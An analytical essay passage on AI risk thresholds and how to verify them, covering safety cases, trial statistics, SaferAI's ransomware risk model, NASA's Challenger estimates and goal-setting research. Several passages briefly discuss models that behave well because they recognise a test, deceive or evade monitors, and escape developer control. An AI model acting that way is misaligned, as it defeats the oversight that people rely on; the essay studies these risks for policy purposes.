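Their main example is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Somebody first decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework instead described setting a target for a model's robustness "based on a safety case". This reverses the order and lets a developer derive the standard from the same argument that is meant to show the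 model meets it.

Other developers make claims that are too vague to check, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and West contrast these claims with safety integrity levels, which state how much a protective system must reduce a risk. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would become dangerous once every ten years, and the regulator tolerates one explosion in 50,000 years. The emergency valve must then reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. That puts it in level 3, which covers factors from 1,000 to 10,000. Engineers can test whether a valve meets this requirement.

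Khlaaf and West worry most about military uses. An official who sees that an AI system has a "safety case" may wrongly assume that it meets defence standards and approve it. They also fear that a lower standard for AI in war could spread to policing or the power supply, because military and civilian standards influence each other. They document the changes in vocabulary well, but the spread to civilian standards is a prediction.

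They propose that legislatures, courts and civil society set tolerances for AI together. In the meantime, they would hold AI to the existing military and engineering standards for each use. They admit that agreeing on tolerances could take years or decades.

It is hard to tie safety to a particular use when people can use a model for almost anything. A defence ministry can refuse to let a model choose targets, but that doesn't stop a model from helping a stranger make a pathogen, or from escaping its developer's control before anyone has bought it. Khlaaf and West regard misuse and alignment as separate from safety in the engineering sense. They agree with Russell about who should decide, but their standards would not serve the same purpose as his extinction limit.

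Many experts share their concerns about companies. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and GovAI, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
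| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
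| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts surveyed cared most about verifiability, but they also agreed that nobody has reliable methods for estimating risk, which makes a risk threshold very hard to verify. They still wanted risk thresholds to inform release decisions, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, so its results may overstate support for them. Fewer than half of the people invited took part.

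### The tolerance behind every release

Defenders of numerical limits reply that every release already implies a tolerated risk, so a company would do better to state the tolerance it is using. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes this point about a company that blamed its vague limits on the immature science of risk assessment.

Ziosi and colleagues found that companies tend to judge each danger separately and often don't consider how they add up. If a company accepts four independent dangers with a 1% chance each, it accepts about a 3.9% chance that at least one will occur, perhaps without anyone having decided that this total was reasonable.

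This reply only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. It shows that not knowing the present risk is no excuse for failing to disclose how much risk one would accept. But applying a limit requires an estimate of the risk, which the reply does not provide. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) propose wide safety margins and thresholds that are "good, not perfect", but they concede that estimates may suggest a very broad range rather than a clear line.

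When the limit falls inside the range of credible estimates, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the limit is 1% and credible estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, Russell would block the release until the developer showed that the risk was below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would allow it until somebody showed that the risk was high enough to justify interfering. They defend this choice openly, arguing that restrictions on freedom need justification, but they do not say how large a risk would be enough. Their argument covers only public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions.

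Khlaaf and West can largely accept the reply, because they too want the judgement made in public. But they deny that publishing a number entitles a company to make that judgement. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* supports them, noting that companies write the standards they are graded by and seem to set aside safety commitments that conflict with a release.

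A published number at least gives critics something specific to criticize. Outsiders could explain exactly what was wrong with xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20, but they could say little about a promise of "appropriate safety margins". A precise figure can also make an unverified claim look like engineering. A company could make this less likely by publishing its risk tolerance separately from any claim to have met it. Legislators could then reject the tolerance as too high without first auditing the company's risk estimate.

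## Whether anyone can tell that a target has been met

A published number gives critics something to attack, but they cannot hold its owner to it unless they can find out that the owner missed it. Suppose a government promises to halve the danger of AI hacking. Whatever happens next, ministers can say that things would have been twice as bad without them. They would have much more trouble explaining away a failure if they had promised that hospitals would suffer at most half as many break-ins by AI agents in 2030 as in 2027, with the national cybersecurity agency counting them from compulsory reports. That promise has five things the vaguer one lacks:

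- an event that investigators can recognise;
- a baseline, here the count for 2027;
- a date or period;
- a method of measurement;
- a judge other than the people who set the target.

Each of these rules out a way that a target could appear to be met when it hasn't been. For example, if reporting were voluntary, the count could fall because hospitals had become more embarrassed about break-ins and reported fewer of them. An absolute limit such as Russell's doesn't need a baseline, but it needs the other four.

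An independent judge is hard to arrange. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits of AI systems in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Researchers have proposed pooled funding, lists of auditors that a regulator manages and rotates, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Anthropic has taken a small step toward independent review. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, and the trust must approve the reviewers that Anthropic selects.

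Anyone judging whether a target has been met also needs a claim definite enough to be wrong. Anthropic announced that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but the summary of its February 2026 *Risk Report* rates the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 and someone who thinks it is 1 in a million could both accept that description. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticizes forecasts that use words like "significantly" for the same reason. If a forecaster instead predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly damage stays flat, people have a reason to look for the mistake.

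### How many clean trials a limit requires

The most direct way to check a limit on failures is to run the system many times and count them. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

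(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the solution is close to

*p* = 3/*n*

After *n* trials with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below a limit *L*, we need about 3/*L* trials with no failures.

| Limit | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| xAI's former limit of 1 restricted question in 20 | 60 questions |
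| The Conditional AI Safety Treaty's 0.002% a year for each model | 150,000 model-years |
| Russell's 1 in 100 million a year | 300 million system-years |

A company can easily pass a test like xAI's without showing that it meets the limit. A model that answered nine of 200 questions (4.5%) would have passed, but its true rate on questions of that kind could still be nearly 8%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was under 5%, xAI would have needed to see no more than four answers in 200.

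Repeated testing weakens the evidence further. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of giving 60 clean answers by luck. If a developer tests 20 such versions and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one will pass is about 64%. An outside judge therefore has to know about the failed attempts too. The test also rejects many models that meet the target. A model with half the permitted failure rate would fail at least one of 60 questions more than three times out of four, so a developer that has to prove its model meets the target needs either a much safer model or a much longer test.

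At the other end of the table, a million systems running in parallel would take 300 years to accumulate 300 million system-years. Running systems in parallel would not speed up a test of Russell's limit, which covers extinction from AI as a whole. All the systems share one world, so a year in which a million of them run counts as one trial. No one would survive a failure to record it, and collecting the evidence would take 300 million years.

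### Why AI trials count for less

The calculation assumes independent trials of a system that stays the same, and neither assumption holds for AI systems. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy responds badly to a request, the others probably will too. A million copies therefore provide far less evidence than a million separately built machines. Once somebody finds a jailbreak, others can reuse it. Developers also keep changing their models, safeguards and the tools the models can use, and each change makes earlier trials less relevant.

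Survey statisticians have a formula for trials that resemble one another. If *n* trials come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester writes 60 dangerous questions by making ten variations on each of six themes, and the correlation within a theme is 0.5. The 60 questions then provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. Even if all 60 answers were safe, they would show only that the failure rate was below about a quarter, which is not enough to show that it met a limit of one in twenty.

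Testers may also underestimate what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers often give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, and that small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test, as xAI conceded. In its February report, Anthropic had to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about its goals. That argument gets harder to make as models improve, and the company said it hoped to develop assessments that would still work.

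Even a perfect test of a model would not establish a limit on the harm it could cause in the world. A model that answers one in 1,000 restricted questions will answer 10,000 if people ask ten million, and the test cannot show how many of those answers will lead to harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, doubt that observing a model in a laboratory can give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere. Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave under a new load because they designed its parts and know what each one does. AI developers lack this knowledge of their models because the internal structure comes from training.

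Anthropic met this problem with the safety margin in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The company tested for dangerous abilities whenever a model's effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms, grew fourfold. It wanted a model that passed the tests to still be safe after a sixfold increase. Checking that margin in advance requires predicting what a model with six times the effective compute will be able to do, because the only sure way to find out is to train one, which is too late for a warning.

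Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that its tests in one domain had not established the sixfold margin. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The second version of the policy asked for informal forecasts instead of a fixed multiple. Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but it accepted that quantitative predictions might become necessary. The sixfold margin was precise and had a sensible purpose, and anyone could have understood a breach of it, but Anthropic lacked a way to measure it.

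### Managers and engineers at NASA

When engineers cannot observe enough failures, they estimate the risk from what they know about the parts. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and confirming by flight alone that a new airliner meets it would take three billion hours. Manufacturers instead test components, work out which combinations of faults would be fatal, and calculate the chance of each combination. The result depends on the figures and assumptions used, and people who want a particular answer can easily get these wrong.

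The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. He learned that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

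The flight record before the Challenger accident could not show whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate was right. Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th mission, and the 24 clean flights before it showed only that the chance of disaster per flight was below about 12%. A run that long was 79% likely even if the engineers were right. The accident was far more informative, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% on the engineers' figure and 1 in 4,000 on the managers'. By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

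Better evidence was available before the accident. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that about 1 in 25 had failed. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The managers seem to have assumed that the vehicle was as reliable as they required it to be. An AI company with a risk limit to meet will be similarly tempted to assume that it has met the limit.

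### SaferAI's model of a ransomware attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by Murray, Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt so far to calculate a risk from AI in this way. It applies a six-step method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states, and sets out one of them in full, a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees.

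1. *Choose a scenario.* A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in the company's web-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands money.
2. *Break the scenario into factors.* These are the number of gangs, the number of attempts each gang makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. *Estimate the baseline.* The researchers put a value on each factor for a world in which AI gives criminals negligible help.
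4. *Choose indicators of AI's ability.* They used two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. *Estimate the effect of AI.* Experts say how each factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. *Combine the estimates.* A computer draws a value for every factor from an expert's range, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times to produce a range for the total.

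The baseline estimates were as follows.

| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | A separate range for each step of the attack |
| Average ransom, counting victims who pay nothing | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

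The 6.4% is the product of nine probabilities, one for each step that could fail, such as getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and spreading to other machines (65%). With damage rounded to $0.8 million, the yearly total is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The calculation is transparent enough for a reader to dispute any part of it. To get ten gangs, for example, the researchers started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who use rented ransomware. They assumed that around 200 were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those attacked companies of the relevant size. They put the share that both steal and encrypt data at 40%, and the share that get in through a software flaw at 29%. Some of these shares come from industry surveys and others are guesses.

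The simulation estimated that if the gangs used the best AI of late 2025, the yearly damage would be between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold range, with the distribution peaking near $103 million. Because human experts are scarce and slow, the researchers based the simulation on estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity specialists. Nine human experts also assessed this scenario and expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large.

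The human and simulated experts both gave some odd answers. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimates whether the AI could solve easy tasks or hard ones. The simulated experts sometimes estimated that the risk would fall as the AI became more capable. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the total risk, which the researchers attribute partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline. They describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

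If a regulator set a limit of $200 million a year for this kind of attack, the estimate would not show whether the risk was above or below it. The estimate would also not be much help in detecting a tenfold reduction, since cutting the peak value from $103 million to about $10 million would leave it within the simulation's original range.

The exercise is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Simulated and human experts gave similar probabilities for the steps of an attack, differing by 6% on average, but they disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of gangs. Researchers who want a better estimate therefore know to investigate those quantities. Some evidence also suggests that reviewers can catch bad inputs. In the paper on their method, Murray and colleagues report that they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert,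 who objected to all three. They tested only one expert, though, and there is far more data on cybercrime than on most AI dangers.

Comparing a forecast with real losses could reveal a large error but not a small one. The cyber paper cites a survey by the security company Sophos in which the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million within a year. With swings that large, a tenfold increase in damage would probably be noticeable, but a 20% increase would not. Murray and colleagues also left out any improvement in defences and assumed that criminals could bypass a model's safeguards, so a forecast could be wrong for reasons unrelated to its estimate of what AI can do.

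The method has less evidence to draw on as the harm gets worse. Its ranges describe uncertainty about average damage and may miss rare disasters that account for much of the total. It also ignores some connections between factors. For example, more gangs would be likely to join in if attacks succeeded more often. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks limits how high the baseline can be, but by the 3/*n* rule, 30 years without an attack show only that the yearly chance is below about 10%. Loss of control has no baseline in the same sense, because the danger did not exist before AI. Any estimate of that risk would rest almost entirely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives a sceptic no reason to accept the estimate.

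### Halving or cutting tenfold from an unknown start

Even a relative target often requires knowing the exact level of risk, as American medicine shows. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year and called for errors to fall by at least half within five years.

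The two figures came from separate studies, one of hospitals in Colorado and Utah and one of hospitals in New York. In both, doctors read patients' records and judged whether an error was to blame, and reviewers often disagree about such judgements. If the higher figure of 98,000 was right, the country could have met its goal of halving deaths and still had 49,000, more than the lower figure implied at the start. The United States also had no national system for counting errors consistently from year to year. When Lucian Leape and Donald Berwick reviewed progress in 2005, they found many worthwhile changes in hospitals but wrote that the overall effect was hard to see in national statistics. When the deadline came, nobody could show conclusively that the country had missed its goal, or say by how much.

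The starting range is wider for AI catastrophe. Suppose credible estimates of the risk over some period run from 1% to 30%, and a programme promises to cut it tenfold. If the programme succeeds completely, the risk ends up between 0.1% and 3%. An assessor who then estimates the risk at 2% cannot tell from that figure whether it fell fifteenfold from 30% or doubled from 1%.

People can sometimes measure a proportional change in risk without knowing the level of risk. Suppose criminals make an unknown number of attempts *A* each year, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, so the expected number of successes is *A* × *q*. If a new safeguard cuts *q* from 20% to 2%, the expected number falls tenfold whatever the value of *A*. This works as long as *A* stays the same and the tests of *q* resemble real attempts. But criminals may well try more often, or switch to a method that the safeguard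 does not cover.

The share of the danger that a safeguard covers matters a great deal. If it reduces a fraction *s* of the total risk by a factor of *k*, the proportion of the risk that remains is

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

A safeguard that makes half the risk ten times smaller leaves 55% of the total. To cut the total tenfold, a programme has to address at least 90% of the risk, and if it addresses exactly 90%, it must eliminate that part completely. Anyone who claims a tenfold cut therefore needs to know how the risk is divided among its causes, which may be as hard to establish as the total risk.

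### Checkable parts of an uncheckable target

Defenders of ambitious targets can use Edvardsson and Hansson's remedy of pairing a main goal with sub-goals that can be checked. Nobody would then have to check the number in the main goal directly.

After *To Err Is Human*, Congress gave money for patient safety research to a federal health agency, which helped fund a project on catheter infections in Michigan's intensive care units. Doctors could define these infections, count them, and divide by the number of days patients had catheters. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that after staff adopted five simple precautions, such as washing their hands and removing unneeded catheters, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. A fall of about 80% is hard to dismiss, even though the study had no control group.

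Success on one part is weak evidence of success on the whole, however. When Christopher Landrigan and colleagues examined records from ten North Carolina hospitals for 2002 to 2007, they found no significant fall in the overall rate of harm to patients. Preventing catheter infections was worthwhile whether or not it brought the country closer to halving its medical errors. A sub-target that is valuable in itself can therefore justify the effort even if nobody can ever check whether the main target has been met.

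A developer that wants to use sub-targets as proof that it meets a risk limit has to show much more. It needs an explicit argument that the risk will be below the limit if it meets all the sub-targets, and those sub-targets must cover nearly every route to the harm. With the right safeguards, such an argument can save an enormous amount of testing. Suppose a disaster can happen only if four safeguards all fail in the same year, and each has at most a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of disaster is

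(1/100)⁴ = 1 in 100 million

By the 3/*n* rule, a developer needs about 300 failure-free trials of each safeguard, or 1,200 in all, whereas a direct test would need 300 million.

The saving depends entirely on the safeguards failing independently. If a single flaw disables all four once in 10,000 years, the true risk is at least 10,000 times the target, and testing each safeguard separately would probably not reveal the flaw. Shared flaws are a serious possibility in AI. A monitor built from the same model as the system it watches may miss the same things, and a system that has learned to deceive one safeguard may be able to deceive the others.

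Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic estimates of risk with fixed requirements for the events they consider unacceptable. One such requirement is that no single fault may cause a fatal accident. An inspector can check this by going through the design fault by fault, without waiting for accidents. Nobody can yet check a large AI model in that way, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe systems.

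Sub-targets are therefore more convincing for some AI dangers than for others. If the danger is that novices will use a model to make a known weapon, testers can measure how often jailbreaks work and how much the model's answers help, and security staff can test whether outsiders can steal the weights. These measurements do not give a probability of catastrophe, but each covers a step the attacker must complete. For loss of control, researchers do not yet agree on the steps. A developer could test all its safeguards together against the most capable and uncooperative model it has, which would reveal some of the flaws the safeguards share. But 300 such trials without an escape would show only that the chance of an escape was below about 1 in 100 per trial, and only for that model.

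## Experiments on hard goals with no known route

People who propose a risk target with no known way to meet it often hope that the target will push someone to find one. Management researchers have tested similar hopes in experiments. Their results matter more for a company that adopts a hard target and keeps building than for Russell, who would keep a dangerous system off the market whether or not the limit led anyone to a solution.

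### Where hard goals work

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed the leading theory of how goals affect performance. In a 1990 book, they reviewed nearly 400 studies and concluded that people do better with a specific, difficult goal, such as selling 50 magazine subscriptions, than with an instruction to do their best. When people are committed to the goal, have the ability to reach it, and get feedback on their progress, their performance rises steadily with the goal's difficulty and levels off at the limit of their ability.

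Goals work mainly by focusing people's attention and making them work harder and longer, but they can also lead people to change their methods. *Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) describes truck drivers at the Weyerhaeuser timber company who had a hard target for daily trips between the forest and the mill. The drivers started using radios to coordinate, so that a truck was always there when logs were ready to load. They already knew how to use radios, and the target gave them a reason to use them for something new. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks was somewhat similar, since much of it was getting many teams to put a promising idea into practice.

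### When people first have to learn how

In a 1989 study, the psychologists Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman had US Air Force trainees play a simulation of air traffic control, with many rules to learn about fuel, weather and runway length. Trainees with a hard target for the number of planes to land did worse than trainees who only had to do their best. Beginners need nearly all their attention to understand a task like this, and keeping track of a target takes up some of that attention.

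Latham and others suspected that the trainees had the wrong kind of goal. A performance goal is a result to reach, while a learning goal is something to find out. A novice golfer could aim for a score of 95, or aim to master the swing and learn which club suits which shot.

Winters and Latham (1996), in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, gave 114 business students either a simple or a complex scheduling task. On the simple task, students with a target for results produced more correct schedules than students just doing their best. On the complex task, students with a learning goal did better than both of those groups and used more methods that worked. Seijts and Latham ran a similar test with 96 people in *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals* (2001). People with a hard target for results did worse than people doing their best, and a learning goal produced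 the best results.

The most detailed of these experiments is in *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004). Each of 170 business students ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, each representing a year. Each started with 7% of the market and could act in ten areas, such as advertising, cost control and alliances with other companies. After the eighth round the government deregulated the industry, which made the strategies that had worked until then much less effective. One group had to reach 21% of the market, another had to find and use at least six strategies for gaining market share, and a third had to do its best.

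| Goal | Students | Average share in years 2, 8 and 13 | Share in year 13 | Students who reached 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and use six strategies | 50 | 9.3% | 11.1% | 8 |
| Do your best | 59 | 6.7% | 7.5% | 6 |
| Reach 21% of the market | 61 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 1 |

On average, the students aiming for 21% finished with less of the market than they started with. The gap between them and the do-your-best group was small enough to be due to chance, so this experiment shows that the hard target failed to help, but not that it did harm. Students with the learning goal spent about eight minutes on each decision, compared with seven for those with the 21% target. The learning-goal students also bought more information about the industry and stayed more committed to their goal.

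Some of the learning group's advantage may have come from a hint. The simulation contained seven especially effective strategies, five before deregulation and two after it. The researchers told the learning group that earlier players had found and used six, so these students knew there were at least six to look for. They told the performance group only that 21% was difficult but attainable. Even with the hint, 42 of the 50 students in the learning group fell short of 21%.

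Seijts and Latham recommend performance goals for work that people already know how to do, where a learning goal would waste their time. When success depends on "innovation that has yet to emerge", they recommend a specific and demanding learning goal. In AI, a performance goal might be to reduce the chance of losing control of a model to below 0.002% a year. A learning goal might be to develop and test three ways of detecting a model that hides its abilities. Anthropic's goal of launching "moonshot" security projects is closer to a learning goal.

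However, a team can meet a learning goal with three methods that barely work. In the phone company game, each student's market share soon showed whether a strategy was any good. Researchers working on loss of control have no such score, so somebody has to judge whether their findings are valuable.

A goal's precision may make little difference in creative work. *SMART goals are no more effective for creative performance than do-your-best goals* (2024) compared SMART goals, which are specific, measurable and have a deadline, with instructions to do one's best and with open goals that invite people to explore. As its title states, the SMART goals had no advantage.

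### The theory of stretch goals

Managers use the term "stretch goal" for a goal that seems impossible. In *Mission impossible?*, Cunha, Giustiniano and colleagues (2017) write that a stretch goal must be both extremely difficult and extremely novel, so that people cannot reach it just by working harder. They cite Steve Kerr, an organisational psychologist who worked at General Electric, for the point that a goal is not a stretch goal if people already know how to reach it. An AI risk target with no known way to meet it fits this description.

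Advocates of stretch goals can cite some successes. The first estimates for cleaning up Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, were 70 years and $36 billion, but the job took 10 years and cost about $6 billion. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why setting stretch goals is a double-edged sword*, Toyota gave its engineers a year to double a car's fuel efficiency, and they tried 80 hybrid technologies on the way to the Prius. But Volkswagen's engineers, who also faced a goal that seemed impossible, cheated on emissions tests.

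Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011), in *The paradox of stretch goals*, offer a theory that the results differ so much because the outcome depends on recent success and spare resources. People who have recently succeeded tend to see a seemingly impossible goal as an opportunity and look widely for ideas. People who have recently failed are more likely to see it as a threat and fall back on what they know. Spare money and staff time matter because the search involves many experiments, most of which will fail, and an organisation without reserves may not survive the failures.

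The paradox in the title is that the organisations best placed to use a stretch goal have the least reason to want one. A successful company with plenty of cash can carry on as it is. A struggling company is drawn to a dramatic goal because it needs a dramatic improvement, but it lacks the confidence and reserves to pursue the goal properly.

The theory describes tendencies, and there are exceptions. Southwest Airlines' survival was at stake after its already small fleet shrank, so it decided to turn its planes around at the gate in 10 minutes, and it succeeded. *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* (See, Miller and Sitkin, 2023) reviews later research and still concludes that stretch goals tend to demotivate people unless an organisation has both recent success and spare resources. In the paper's national survey, about half the people said their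 employer had used a stretch goal in the past year.

A leading AI company may have few spare resources in this sense, even if it has a great deal of money, because competition may lead it to commit nearly all its researchers and computing power to the next model. Its recent successes have mostly been in making models more capable, which may not give its staff much confidence that they can control those models. If the theory is right, a company would do better to set aside people and computing power for safety research before announcing a target that seems impossible.

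### A few large successes

The success stories are a biased sample, because people who write about stretch goals tend to choose companies that did well. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by assigning goals at random in a simulation based on People Express, an American airline. Players ran a new airline for ten simulated years. Every quarter they decided on aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and the range of services to offer. If the fleet grew faster than the trained staff, service got worse and customers left. Each player or team ran the airline three times, and only the last run counted.

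The first experiment involved 39 teams of managers on an executive business course. Some teams had a goal of $315 million in total profit, and the others had a goal of $60 million. In the second, 59 students played alone, with yearly goals and small cash bonuses for meeting them. Gary and colleagues based the goals on a pilot in which players tried to do their best. The stretch goal was a profit that only the top tenth of pilot players had reached, and the moderate goal was the median profit.

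Stretch goals did not significantly raise mean or median profit in either experiment, but they made the results much more uneven. The standard deviation of profit was $219 million for teams with the stretch goal and $113 million for teams without it. Among the students, it was $527 million with the stretch goal and $115 million without it. The median team with a stretch goal made only $6 million, while a few very successful teams raised the mean to $144 million. For teams with the moderate goal, the mean and median were both between $112 million and $120 million.

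About 19% of the teams and 13% of the students with stretch goals reached or nearly reached them. Since 10% of the pilot players had done as well without a target, the stretch goals may have caused very few of these successes.

The stretch goals made students search more boldly. They were more willing to take risks before the final run, and they more often changed a decision by over 30% from one quarter to the next. But a bold change in a complicated business usually fails, and repeated failure reduced their commitment to the goal. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average commitment fell from 5.4 before the first run to 4.0 before the last, while it rose from 5.8 to 6.1 among students with the moderate goal.

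The finding that stretch goals did not raise average profits is weaker than it sounds. Students with stretch goals made a mean profit of $362 million, more than twice the other group's $149 million, but results varied so widely that a sample of 59 could not show whether the difference was due to luck. Gary and colleagues also compared the means on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the largest profits. That makes sense for judging how a typical company will do, but an investor who owns shares in all the companies cares about their total profit.

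Gary told UNSW BusinessThink that stretch goals suit an investor who needs only one company in ten to pay off, and are a bad idea for a family whose wealth is mostly in one business. Research can resemble the investor's position, because everyone can use a discovery once somebody has made it. Suppose ten teams work independently on a hard problem and each has a 13% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

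1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

The calculation assumes that the problem has a solution. If there is an even chance that it has none, the figure falls to about 38%, and adding more teams cannot raise it above 50%.

Releasing AI systems is more like the family business, except that other people's lives are also at stake. If ten developers each rely on an untested safety method and nine of the methods fail, even a brilliant success by the tenth does not undo the harm from the others. A goal that makes people gamble can therefore be useful in research that can fail safely, but dangerous in decisions about whether to release a model.

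### How goals come down

Richard Cyert and James March gave a simple account of how organisations lower their goals in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They proposed that an organisation's goal for the next period is a weighted average of its last goal (*G*), its own last result (*E*), and the last results of comparable organisations (*C*):

*G*ₜ = *a*₁*G*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₂*E*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₃*C*ₜ₋₁

The three weights add up to 1. Suppose a company sets a goal of 100, achieves 20, and has competitors that also achieve 20. If the old goal has a weight of 0.7, the next goal is

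0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76

If nobody's results improve, the goal falls to about 33 after five periods. No one has to decide to abandon it, since each reduction looks like a modest adjustment to experience. Because of the third term, weak competitors also lower a company's goals, even when its own results are good.

Gary and colleagues used a similar formula to estimate what their students were aiming for, weighting the assigned goal by each student's commitment to it. Before the last run, students with stretch goals were aiming for 47% less profit than they had been assigned, and students with moderate goals for 18% less. Once players' aspirations had fallen to match their results, they had little reason to look for a better strategy. Players close to bankruptcy stopped trying to grow and focused on staying in business.

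Even after lowering their aspirations, the students with stretch goals aimed for $438 million on average, nearly four times the other group's $117 million. This suggests that people who have partly given up on a stretch goal can still aim higher than they would with an easy one. However, these figures are estimates from questionnaires, and aiming higher did not reliably produce higher profits.

Breaking a remote goal into nearer ones might slow the decline. Au and Feldman confirmed in 2024 that people are more willing to make an effort when a goal is close, according to FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in a database of replications. But the students in the second airline experiment had yearly goals as well as a final one, and their commitment still fell. The yearly goals may have been too hard to give them any early successes.

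Lowering a profit goal after several bad years is often sensible, because the results show what the business can do. Repeated failure to meet a limit on the risk of catastrophe is a much worse reason to raise that limit, if the public based it on how much danger it would accept.

### People who just miss

People who miss a goal can also falsely claim to have met it. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested this on 154 undergraduates, who had one minute in each of seven rounds to make words out of seven letters. One group tried to do its best. Another had a goal of nine words a round, which only about a tenth of people in a pilot had managed. Students in a third group had the same goal and could take $2 from an envelope for each round in which they met it. The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported, in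 what they believed was an anonymous process, whether they had made nine valid words in each round. The researchers could match each report to a workbook because every student had a unique set of letters in a final round.

Students with a goal falsely claimed success in 11% of the rounds in which they fell short, on average, compared with 3% for students told to do their best. Among students with a goal, the rate was 13% with the cash reward and 8% without it, so a goal encouraged lying even when there was no money to gain. The goals had no clear effect on students' work. Students with goals made around six valid words a round and the others around five and a half, a difference that could be due to chance.

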